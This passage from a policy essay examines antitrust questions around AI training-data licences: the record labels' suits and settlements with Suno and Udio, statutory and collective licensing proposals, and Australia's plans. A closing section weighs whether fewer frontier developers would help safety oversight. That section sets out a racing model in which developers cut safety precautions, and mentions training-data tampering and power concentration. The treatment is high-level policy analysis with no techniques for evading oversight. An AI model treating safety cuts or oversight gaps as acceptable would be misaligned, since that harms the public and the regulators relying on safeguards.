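Equity can have a similar effect. If a publisher owns 1% of an AI developer, and licensing its work to a start-up would reduce the developer's value by $1 billion, the publisher's shares would lose $10 million, so it would turn down a $5 million licence that it would otherwise accept. The effect matters only if the stake is large relative to the fee. Disney's $1 billion would buy about 0.2% of OpenAI at a valuation of $500 billion. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, another antitrust statute, covers share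 purchases that may substantially reduce competition, but a stake this small is unlikely to do so.

A rights holder's promise not to license a particular competitor would be the easiest term to challenge, especially if the developer had little use for the data itself. Alcoa reportedly had contracts in which power companies agreed not to supply its competitors, even though it had little use for the power. Unlike Alcoa, an AI developer that trained on the data could argue that it had paid for something other than exclusion.

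### Immunity for lawsuits and approved settlements

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies may lobby the government without breaking the Sherman Act, even when they intend to hurt competitors. In Pennington, the coal case that Oliver Williamson studied, the Supreme Court held that the large coal producers and the union could lobby for a minimum wage at companies that supplied coal to the government, even if they wanted to drive out smaller producers. Their private agreement on wages did not get the same protection.

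The doctrine also covers lawsuits, unless they are shams. Columbia Pictures and other film studios sued a hotel company for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to its guests. The studios lost, and the hotel company argued that their suit was an attempt to suppress competition. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled for the studios because a reasonable company could have expected to win the copyright suit. Judges disagree so much about AI training that few of the current copyright suits could count as shams.

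A private settlement is a contract rather than a request to the government, so it generally gets no antitrust immunity, even if a judge then dismisses the case. The law is less clear when a judge approves the terms. During the Google Books case, Randal Picker warned that approval might protect the whole arrangement from antitrust suits, even though the hearing was unlikely to include serious antitrust analysis. He proposed that the judge add a "no Noerr" clause saying that approval gave no immunity. Such a clause would be a simple precaution in any class settlement that covers future conduct, though it would matter less in Anthropic's, which doesn't restrict other developers.

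The doctrine is a bigger problem for Lemley and Noti-Victor's main theory. If a judge made everyone pay because incumbents had licences, a start-up's injury would come from the ruling, and the Supreme Court has said that valid government action is not a Sherman Act violation. The start-up could reply that it was challenging the licences, not the ruling. I doubt this argument would succeed unless the licences also contained terms that restricted competitors directly.

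### The record companies, Udio and Suno

Antitrust law is more likely to matter in music. The three largest record companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) have roughly two-thirds of recorded music revenue, so the developer of a new music generator has fewer sources for a large catalogue than a developer looking for news. In June 2024 the three companies sued the start-ups Udio and Suno, whose software turns a written description into a song. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* called the lawsuits a kind of collective action that industries such as film and television had mostly avoided.

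The companies did not settle together, however. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits* (2026) reported in June that Sony was the only one of the three still suing Udio. In April, the judge refused to dismiss Sony's claim that Udio got around YouTube's protections against downloading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

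| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled, October 2025 | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled, November 2025 | Settled, November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing in June 2026 | Still suing |

Universal's deal with Udio included a payment for past use and licences for a new service. Udio also stopped letting users download their songs, which now stay on its platform. Warner's settlement lets Suno use artists' names, voices and compositions if the artists opt in (ArtistDirect, *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack*, 2026). Suno also agreed to replace its old models with licensed ones and to limit downloads. The companies have not published the prices.

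These settlements are closer to *Actavis* than Anthropic's is, because record companies and music generators compete for listeners. A song that users cannot download is unlikely to end up on Spotify, where it would compete with the record companies' own releases. There are legitimate reasons to limit downloads, including the risk that an AI-generated song copies an existing one. If the record companies had won in court, they might have been able to shut down the old models completely, so a limit on downloads from those models isn't obviously excessive. The limit is harder to justify for models trained only on licensed music, though copyright owners can usually attach conditions to a licence.

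A judge using Hemphill and Hovenkamp's test would ask what Suno and Udio received in return for accepting the limits. An unusually cheap licence could have the same effect as Solvay's cash. Lemley and Noti-Victor report that after antitrust officials started challenging open payments, drug companies began hiding them in other transactions. Warner sold Suno the concert listings service Songkick as part of their settlement, so a judge might ask whether the price was fair. There is no public evidence that it was unfair.

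Suno has since shown that a music generator does not need all three major record companies. Its v6 models came out on September 9, 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno developed them with Warner and two smaller companies, BMG and Believe, and that Suno says it used no data from Universal or Sony. If that is right, one large licence and a few smaller ones may be enough for a newcomer, and an exclusive deal with a single record company would not shut other developers out of the market.

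But Suno has another source of data that a newcomer lacks. It makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers, and it used these preferences to train v6. It attracted many of those users with models trained on unlicensed music. Universal and Sony also dispute that v6 is free of their recordings. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

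That argument comes from a second suit against Suno, which Universal and Sony labels filed on September 18. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the suit covers 60,202 more recordings. At the maximum of $150,000 each, damages would be about $9 billion. Few start-ups could refuse a settlement for long with that much at stake, even if they expected to win.

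From the start, Suno has accused the record companies of anticompetitive behaviour. In August 2024, Axios' *AI music startup Suno hits back at record labels* (2024) reported Suno's claim that they were using copyright suits to fend off competition. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* quotes Suno's allegation that the labels "extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. Suno repeated the accusation in its October 2026 answer to the second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

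But Suno is using the allegation as a defence called copyright misuse. If the defence succeeds, the record companies cannot enforce the copyrights they misused until they stop the misuse, but Suno wins no damages. The allegation is weak evidence about the settlements because its wording hardly changed after Warner settled and it doesn't identify any licence term that keeps other developers out.

The musicians' union has also sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) identifies the AI companies as Suno and Udio. The dispute is over a labour contract, but if the union wins, the record companies may charge the next developer more.

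### Rights holders who bargain together

Rights holders can also harm competition by agreeing with each other. If Universal, Sony and Warner jointly decided what to charge AI developers, or which ones to refuse, they would risk violating the automatic ban on price-fixing. Suing together is much safer, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects it. The three companies settled at different times, and Universal licensed Udio but not Suno, which suggests they have been bargaining separately.

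Joint bargaining can be useful if separate deals would cost too much. Songwriters founded the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers (ASCAP) in 1914 because they could not monitor every bar and restaurant that played their songs. It sold a single licence for all its members' work. In 1932 it charged radio stations 5% of their advertising revenue. When it later demanded 15%, the stations switched to music that was out of copyright or came from BMI, a competitor that broadcasters had set up.

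The Justice Department sued both organisations in 1941, arguing that they were fixing prices by pooling songs that would otherwise compete. They settled by accepting court orders that still apply. Each organisation must license anyone who asks, treat similar customers alike and let a judge set the fee if it and a customer cannot agree. Songwriters can still license their work directly. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the single licence was not automatically illegal, because no songwriter could have offered that product alone.

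A group of authors or publishers that licensed its members' works for AI training could defend itself in the same way. It would have a stronger case if it saved developers thousands of separate negotiations and its members could still make their own deals. A few large news companies that can each negotiate with OpenAI would have a much weaker case. News publishers sought an exemption from antitrust law so that they could bargain jointly with large platforms, but the bill they supported died in the Senate in 2022.

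Sawkar's history also shows how competition between such groups can disappear. Radio stations could once choose between ASCAP and BMI, but a streaming service now needs licences from both. AI developers are probably more like the early radio stations, because a model can learn to write from many different books. If developers came to need every group's licence, each group could charge a high price, and a newcomer would have to pay all of them before it could start.

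### Inquiries into Google's use of publishers' work

Outside the United States, antitrust authorities are looking mostly at Google. Many publishers share Penske's objection to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has shown above its search results since 2024. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers* explains that the investigation covers whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and whether it gives itself access to content that competing AI developers cannot get on comparable terms.

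The question of access has more to do with whether new developers can enter the market. Google owns YouTube, whose rules forbid other developers from using its videos for training. Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube anyway and is now being sued for it. If the Commission made Google share access on fair terms, a newcomer might have a lawful alternative, though it would still need permission from the music's owners wherever copyright law requires it.

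In the first half of 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reopened a case about Google's use of news. Its theory is that publishers depend on Google so heavily that Google can dictate terms. CADE had dismissed an earlier version of the case in 2024, after its own economists found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took and had no incentive to exclude competitors. That finding seriously weakens the new case, but the economists were studying links and short extracts rather than AI summaries. Several later studies have found that AI summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites, and one measured a 15% fall for English-language Wikipedia articles.

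In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator required Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews and of AI training. This might help other developers slightly, since Google would have to offer publishers something for material it now gets through its power in search.

ICLE, a think tank that has received funding from Google, argues that most of these authorities are pursuing the wrong problem. If a new company with no market power published the same summaries, publishers would lose just as many readers, but there would be no antitrust case. ICLE thinks copyright law should decide whether publishers get paid, and antitrust authorities should ask whether Google uses its search engine to steer people away from other AI products. I think this is mostly right, and notably, a group with ties to Google sees a plausible case against the company. But the two problems overlap, because Google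 can use its power over publishers to get material that a start-up would have to buy.

### Evidence for a strong case

No known AI licence has all the facts needed for a strong American antitrust case. Such a case is easiest to imagine in music. Suppose a company with 70% of the market for music generators signed five-year exclusive licences with Universal, Sony and Warner. A start-up with funding and a working model offered each label the same price, and all three refused. The company then raised its subscription fees, and its emails showed that it had paid an extra $200 million for exclusivity because it expected the start-up to fail without a licence.

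The start-up could then prove market power, harm to customers and its own readiness to enter. It could also point to the extra payment, as the FTC did in *Actavis*. The company might reply that nobody would have invested in licensed music without exclusivity, but Suno's non-exclusive partners would be good evidence against that. If only one of the three licences were exclusive, the case would be much weaker.

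Most of this evidence is in confidential contracts and internal emails, so an outsider can rarely tell whether a case is worth bringing. Drug companies have to send their patent settlements to the FTC, and Lemley and Noti-Victor report that this requirement has reduced payments like those in *Actavis*. They suggest a similar rule for other intellectual property settlements. It would cost little compared with a trial, but to be useful in AI it would also have to cover licences signed without a lawsuit.

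## Whether statutory or collective licences would keep entry open

A judge can use antitrust law to strike down an exclusive contract, but can rarely use it to make a rights holder license works to a start-up. Peukert and García would give start-ups a right of access in advance through a statutory licence, which lets anyone use works on fixed terms for a fixed or regulated fee. García's version would cover far fewer works than Peukert's.

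### Two licences set by law

Under Peukert's proposal, a developer would buy one blanket licence from a public authority or a collecting society and could then train on copyrighted material from across the web. A rate-setting body similar to the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some music royalties, would review the fee periodically, considering how much each type of data improves a model. Collecting societies would pass the money on to copyright owners large and small.

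A statutory licence would spare a start-up the cost of finding and negotiating with each owner. It could also cover works whose owners nobody can find, which no private licence can. But Peukert would offer the licence to all "qualified" developers, and demanding qualifications could themselves become a barrier.

García would leave most private bargaining alone. An owner could give one developer exclusive rights for about six months, after which any developer could use the same material at a rate set by law. The law would deliberately set that rate a little worse than a negotiated one. Lawyers call this a penalty default, a rule that people have good reason to bargain around. Owners could avoid the legal rate by not signing exclusive deals.

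Suppose an owner could earn $40 million a year from an exclusive licence, or $30 million a year from three ordinary licences at $10 million each. Without García's rule, it would choose the exclusive licence. Under the rule, with a statutory rate of $6 million a year per licence, choosing exclusivity would earn it $20 million in the first six months, $9 million in the next six, and $18 million in each later year. The ordinary licences would therefore pay better.

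García's rule is weakened because only exclusive deals trigger it, and many of the best-known AI licences are not exclusive. A publisher could license its work to Google and Meta and still refuse a start-up. The rule would not have helped Ross Intelligence either, because Thomson Reuters had refused to license its headnotes but had not promised them to anyone else.

An older American law had a broader trigger. In 1909 Congress feared that the Aeolian Company, which had exclusive contracts with many music publishers, would control the market for player-piano rolls. It therefore let any company make rolls of a song for two cents a copy once the song's owner had made one or let anyone else make one. According to Tushnet (2026), in *Panel 6*, the law professor Daniel Gervais cited this licence as a measure against monopoly at a 2026 symposium in Berkeley. A similar trigger for AI would cover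 News Corp's archives, which OpenAI and Meta have both licensed. It might also cover Thomson Reuters' headnotes, since the company reportedly trains its own products on them.

### Licences that owners choose to join

Collecting societies already sell some blanket licences without new law. Those from the Copyright Clearance Center are voluntary and non-exclusive, and cover only owners who have opted in. Its chief executive describes two kinds for AI (Armstrong, 2025, *Copyright + Technology Conference 2025 Keynote Address*). One lets a company use articles in its internal AI systems, for example to train a model, summarise research or search documents. The other lets developers train publicly available systems, but allows very limited output from the trained models.

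Statutory and collective licences both offer the same terms across many owners. Companies told the Center in early 2023 that they did not want licences for a single narrow use, because their projects kept changing and they had to go back to each owner for permission. A start-up would probably find uniform terms even more useful, since it has fewer lawyers. But a voluntary licence is only as useful as the works it covers, and publishers with the most valuable archives may prefer private deals. The licences are also hard to set up and run. Armstrong says that designing one takes a year or more, and that some new ventures have faded within two years.

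Peukert also mentions an AI licence from VG WORT, the German society that collects money for writers and publishers. Australia's equivalent, Copyright Agency (2026), extended its business licence in May 2025 so that employees could put news articles into AI prompts. Copyright Agency reports that British publishers can now opt in to a collective licence for generative AI. Licences for office use bring rights holders some income, but they do little to help a company train a frontier model.

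### How the fee affects entry

Offering every developer the same licence does not guarantee that a newcomer can afford it. Suppose an incumbent has annual revenue of $20 billion and an entrant has $20 million, and each trains on 10 trillion tokens a year. A rate-setting body wants the two to pay rights holders about $200 million in total. The figures in the table are invented.

| Fee | Incumbent pays | Entrant pays | Share of incumbent's revenue | Share of entrant's revenue |
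|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | 0.5% | 500% |
| $10 per million tokens | $100 million | $100 million | 0.5% | 500% |
| 1% of revenue | $200 million | $200,000 | 1% | 1% |

The flat fee leaves the barrier to entry in place, because the entrant would owe five times its revenue. Charging by the amount of text is no better if the entrant needs as much text as the incumbent to train a comparable model. Peukert expects larger firms to pay more, partly because they use more data, but a revenue-based fee would ensure this more reliably.

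An entrant that owes a percentage of its revenue also pays nothing until it has customers. In the earlier investment example, an unavoidable $100 million fee turned an expected gain of $50 million into an expected loss of $50 million. If that company succeeded and kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, a 1% royalty would take 5% of the profit and reduce the company's $3 billion value by about $150 million. The investors have a 15% chance of success, so the royalty would cost them $22.5 million on average, and they would still invest.

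Charging a percentage of revenue also has problems. Google could argue that little of its search revenue comes from AI, and a developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to share. Owners would probably ask for a minimum payment, but even $5 million a year would take a quarter of this entrant's revenue. Several collecting societies might also want a share. If the societies for text, music, images and film each charged 5%, the entrant would owe 20%.

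### Dividing the money among millions of owners

At the Berkeley symposium, Sag objected that nobody could divide the money sensibly. ASCAP, which licenses songs, does not send cheques under $100 or direct deposits under $1. Sag argued that this works because songwriters whose work earns almost nothing go unpaid. AI training uses writing by billions of people, including everyone who has posted on social media, and developers cannot trace which works made a model better. If two billion people shared $1 billion equally, each would get 50 cents, which is below ASCAP's minimum for either kind of payment.

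A collecting society could instead pay only the large owners, but they can already make private deals. Sag therefore regards the scheme as a tax, and thinks a government that wants to tax AI companies for a good cause should tax them directly.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a statutory licence would pay every creator fairly. It matters less for entry, because the developer gets the same permission however the society divides the fee. The Authors Guild's narrower demand, payment only for professional work, would also make the fee easier to divide.

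Some earlier government schemes for licensing orphan works failed because they were too laborious. Jennifer Urban, another speaker at the symposium, said that Canada, Japan, South Korea, Hungary and Britain together issued fewer than 1,000 such licences between 1999 and 2015. A blanket licence would avoid this problem if the developer did not have to search for each owner first.

### Losing the right to refuse

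Copyright owners object most strongly to losing the right to refuse a licence. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and other creative groups, argues that owners can negotiate a fair price only if they can turn down a bad offer. Under a statutory licence, a developer that disliked an owner's price could pay the official rate instead.

Owners have reason to worry about that rate. The two-cent fee for piano rolls and records did not change until 1978, although consumer prices had risen about sevenfold by then. Peukert's periodic reviews should prevent anything so extreme, but owners would still depend on the reviewers' decisions.

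Some people do not want to sell their work at any price. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who helped found the organisation behind a fan fiction archive with more than 17 million works, compared payment for AI training to a dinner guest offering the host money. Fan writers share their work outside the commercial system, and payment would not make up for its use in AI training.

But the right to refuse also allowed Thomson Reuters to withhold its headnotes from Ross. No law can preserve that right for every owner and also guarantee access for every entrant. A common compromise is to let owners opt out of the licence, but those with the best archives would gain the most from opting out and selling privately. A start-up might then get a cheap licence that left out the material it most wanted.

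Peukert acknowledges that a statutory licence might be criticised for discouraging private negotiation, but considers a patchwork of exclusive deals a greater danger. This argument is weaker now that many rights holders have licensed their work to several developers. It would be much stronger if courts required permission for all training, because private deals could not cover most of the web.

### The precedent from music streaming

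Streaming services once needed a separate licence to reproduce each song. If a service could not find a song's owner, it filed an "address unknown" notice with the Copyright Office. Gervais described the volume of these notices as a sign that the system had broken down. In 2018 the Music Modernization Act replaced song-by-song licensing with a blanket licence and a single administrator, which keeps a database of owners and handles unclaimed royalties.

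This made one part of entry easier, but the same law required newcomers to make the double payment that the first streaming services had accepted. A new service must still negotiate with the record companies, which can refuse to license their recordings for on-demand streaming.

An AI licence could similarly write incumbents' terms into law. A rate-setting body would naturally look at what OpenAI and Google have paid, although their contracts often cover more than training. Incumbents that expected the law could sign a few expensive deals first to push up the rate. Congress could tell the body to disregard those contracts and consider what a new company could afford. Such instructions would have helped small internet radio stations in 2002. The requirement to pay at all would be harder to undo, because owners who had come to rely on the income would fight any attempt to make training free.

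### Relying on fair use instead

If the aim is only to make entry easier, a clear rule that training is fair use would do more than any of these licences, because a newcomer would pay no fee and deal with no administrator. Sag wants Congress to amend the fair use statute to recognise copying as highly transformative when its purpose is to extract information that copyright does not protect. This would reduce a start-up's legal risk, but judges would still weigh the other fair use factors, so the start-up could still spend years in court, as García warns.

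Fair use would also leave authors unpaid for training, and it would not give developers access to paywalled work. A blanket licence might not give them access either, unless the law also required owners to supply their files.

The better policy for entrants therefore depends on what courts decide. If they hold that training is fair use, a statutory licence would add a cost that newcomers could otherwise avoid. If not, a licence priced as a small share of revenue may be the only realistic way for a start-up to train on the web. Legislators who act before the appeals are over have to guess how the courts will rule.

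### Australia's proposals

Australia is considering such a law. In October 2025 its attorney-general ruled out an exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works for free (Rowland, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). The government then consulted on voluntary, statutory and extended collective licences. An extended collective licence, as the law firm Thomson Geer explains, lets a collecting society license the works of non-members as well as members, unless the owners opt out. Like the Google Books settlement, this treats silence as permission, but a society could sell the licence to any developer.

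On September 15, 2026, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential documents describing two AI copyright options. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that one would let a developer train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made deals with enough rights holders. The other would extend collecting societies' licences to non-members. Under both options, creators who wanted to opt out would have to protect their work digitally.

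A quota of deals could entrench incumbents more than the private market does. OpenAI already has about 35 publishing agreements, although few may count towards an Australian quota, while a start-up would have to negotiate every deal. If the quota were ten, the tenth rights holder could demand a very high price, because that deal would give the start-up access to everyone else's work. The extended collective licence would be much better for entrants, provided the societies did not charge a large flat fee.

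Rights holders oppose both options. In an October letter to the prime minister, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups argued that these schemes would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. They also objected to a reported plan to let developers pay into a fund instead. The Digital Creators Coalition adds that the proposals would breach Australia's trade and copyright treaties. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 78% of 1,524 adults in a poll commissioned by Australia's recording industry wanted to keep the requirement for permission. People might answer differently if asked about a scheme that paid creators.

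Unlike some other owners' groups, Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supports extended collective licensing because it would help smaller owners sell their rights. Such licensing might also bring Screenrights more business.

Technology companies are divided too. Anthropic was reportedly offering a pool of money in return for a simple way to make overall deals, according to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026). But Australia's technology industry association, AIIA (2025), prefers voluntary licences and opposes both statutory and extended collective ones. In India, the government has not moved forward with its proposed statutory licence after objections from creators, technology companies and the United States, according to the Digital Creators Coalition, which opposed the licence.

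On November 24 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for developers that do not comply. Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee did not say how the payments should work. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

Even a well-designed Australian licence would help only developers that train in Australia. A start-up that trained in California would still depend on American fair use law. Sag doubts that a statutory scheme could work internationally, because developers can move their training abroad. Gervais is more hopeful about voluntary licences, because a single contract can cover several countries even if the parties disagree about what fair use allows.

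## Whether fewer frontier developers would help or harm safety oversight

García and Peukert propose new licences so that more companies can train AI models, but Korinek and Vipra warn that attempts to make the AI market more competitive "may squarely collide" with efforts to make AI safe. Developers in a close race may cut corners on safety research to get ahead. Korinek and Vipra think governments may have to accept less competition if AI becomes dangerous enough.

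Licence fees, chip costs or mergers could each leave frontier AI to a few firms. The effect on safety would be much the same whatever the cause, so it can be considered separately from whether copyright payments are a good way to reduce the number of developers.

### Natural monopoly and quality regulation

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the same research, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve all the customers more cheaply than several can. Suppose training a leading model costs $2 billion, and 100 million people want to use one. A single developer needs $20 from each customer to cover that cost, while four developers with 25 million customers each need $80. A developer that gains more customers than the others can therefore undercut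 them.

If these economies of scale eventually outweigh the competition observed in 2024, governments will have to oversee a few very large developers, whether or not they would have chosen to.

Vipra and Korinek would have antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers while regulators treat the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. Regulators would have to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, because customers with nowhere else to go cannot punish a company for a bad product. Regulators could require developers to publish test results and describe their precautions, order audits, and issue licences that they could revoke if a model caused certain harms. Vipra and Korinek also suggest that regulators could make frontier developers spend on safety research in proportion to their risks, just as banks must hold capital in proportion to theirs.

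But complying with safety rules has fixed costs too, so they can keep newcomers out in the same way as licence fees.

### Fewer developers to watch

Few people outside the leading companies know how to evaluate a frontier model. If a government employs 60 of them, it can assign 20 to each of three developers but only five to each of twelve. Vipra and Korinek report that some AI safety researchers favour a small number of developers for this reason. The argument gets stronger as oversight becomes more intrusive. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a law placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. It would be much easier to find enough evaluators for three companies than for twelve.

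More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that affects everyone, the total risk is 2% with one developer and almost 10% with five. This assumes the risk at each developer stays the same as others enter. If competition makes each developer less careful, the total rises faster.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could make developers less careful. They were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Two numbers describe each team:

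- its capability, *c*, which is a matter of luck and falls anywhere between 0 and a maximum called μ
- its safety level, *s*, which the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)

The team with the highest value of capability minus safety (*c* − *s*) wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7. The winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

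A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams do not care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

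*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. No team can then do better by changing only its own safety level, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from all three formulas with enmity at its maximum. When μ is 2, luck can give a team up to twice the advantage it could get by dropping all its precautions, and when μ is 10, up to ten times that advantage.

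| Chance of disaster if teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

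More surprisingly, the race in the model gets more dangerous when the teams know more about capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to drop precautions than one that knows nothing. This is a problem for people who want more transparency, because published benchmarks show developers how close their rivals are. But publishing what precautions each company takes would not have the same effect, and might reassure the others.

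In the formula above, halving the enmity between teams, *e*, has the same effect as halving the number of teams, *n*. With five teams and μ at 2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% without any team leaving the race. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

The model gives only weak support for keeping small companies out. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level depends only on its gap to the team in second place, so a newcomer in fourth place does not affect it. If licence fees stop start-ups that would never have caught up, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have the same reasons to race each other.

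The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and every team is equally hostile to every other. Precautions always slow a team down, and no team can learn from another's safety research. It also leaves out customers, regulators and courts. If customers preferred the safer developer, a company that dropped its precautions might fall behind.

### Competing on safety

Amodei believes that something like this already happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes trying to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains one way this works. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. A monopoly would face much less of this pressure because its recruits would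 have no comparable employer to choose instead.

This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and Amodei concedes that commercial pressure also pushes in the opposite direction. The strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf adds that bank inspectors get results because the government can impose serious penalties, which evaluators invited by a company cannot do.

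Having several developers also lets outsiders compare safety results. If a company reports that its model broke a safety rule in 3% of tests, outsiders can't tell whether that is good unless other companies run similar tests. Economists call regulation based on such comparisons "yardstick competition". A regulator overseeing only one developer would depend heavily on what that developer said was feasible.

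The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average in the December 2025 edition was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed the criteria in between. IBM, which is not at the frontier, scored 95, while xAI scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. The low average shows that having many competitors does not make companies open, and competition may even give them a reason to keep secrets.

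The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. An industry of only the top three would have had a better average. But an outside panel has to grade partly on what companies publish, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as carelessness.

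### The dangers of relying on one company

Having more developers makes a disaster that spreads beyond one company's customers more likely, but many failures do not spread. If five developers each serve a fifth of hospitals and a faulty update makes one model give dangerous medical advice, the other four-fifths of hospitals can carry on. If every hospital uses that model, they all get the bad advice. Vipra and Korinek worry about this kind of shared failure, which could come from a hidden bias, an attacker who tampers with the training data, or a developer that suddenly withdraws access.

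They also point out that a concentrated industry might advance faster. A company with monopoly profits can afford a larger training run than one that competes on price, and a few rich companies might corner the supply of chips and researchers. The race model leaves this out. Its teams choose how careful to be, but their capabilities do not depend on how much money they make.

Regulators may also find it harder to stand up to a dominant company. Such a company has more money at stake and so more reason to lobby, and it might persuade the government to adopt weak safety rules or rules that mainly burden its competitors. Vipra and Korinek call this regulatory capture and consider it one of the main risks of concentration. A government that relied on one developer for defence or tax collection could also hardly threaten to shut it down. Korinek and Vipra also warn that whoever controlled an AI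 that could do any cognitive work might gain power well beyond the economy.

Fewer developers are easier to watch but may be harder to control, and which effect is larger probably depends on how few remain. Going from twelve to four would save inspectors a lot of work and still leave them companies to compare, while going from four to one would save less work and leave no other company for comparison.

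### Oversight in the United States

American states have written laws that deal mainly with the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". Such a company must have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, have annual revenue of more than $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Under the section set out in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of costs. It must renew the statement every two years. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it must also publish a safety framework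 and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The revenue threshold protects start-ups from most of these costs, but it also means that an independent newcomer could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and avoid the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold. A laboratory owned by Amazon would face those duties from the start, because Amazon's revenue counts. If licence fees push newcomers to sell themselves to large companies, more of them would be covered from the start, which would help oversight, though unintentionally.

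Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A $5 million audit would equal 1% of the revenue of a company just above New York's threshold, but only 0.01% of OpenAI's. Good auditors will be scarce at first, so the law will be easier to carry out with only a few companies to audit.

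Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes the reports that states receive as confidential, so the public may not learn much from them. Narayan proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare developers.

The federal government has taken a different approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their best models. The order states that it does not require licensing. About ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal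 website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

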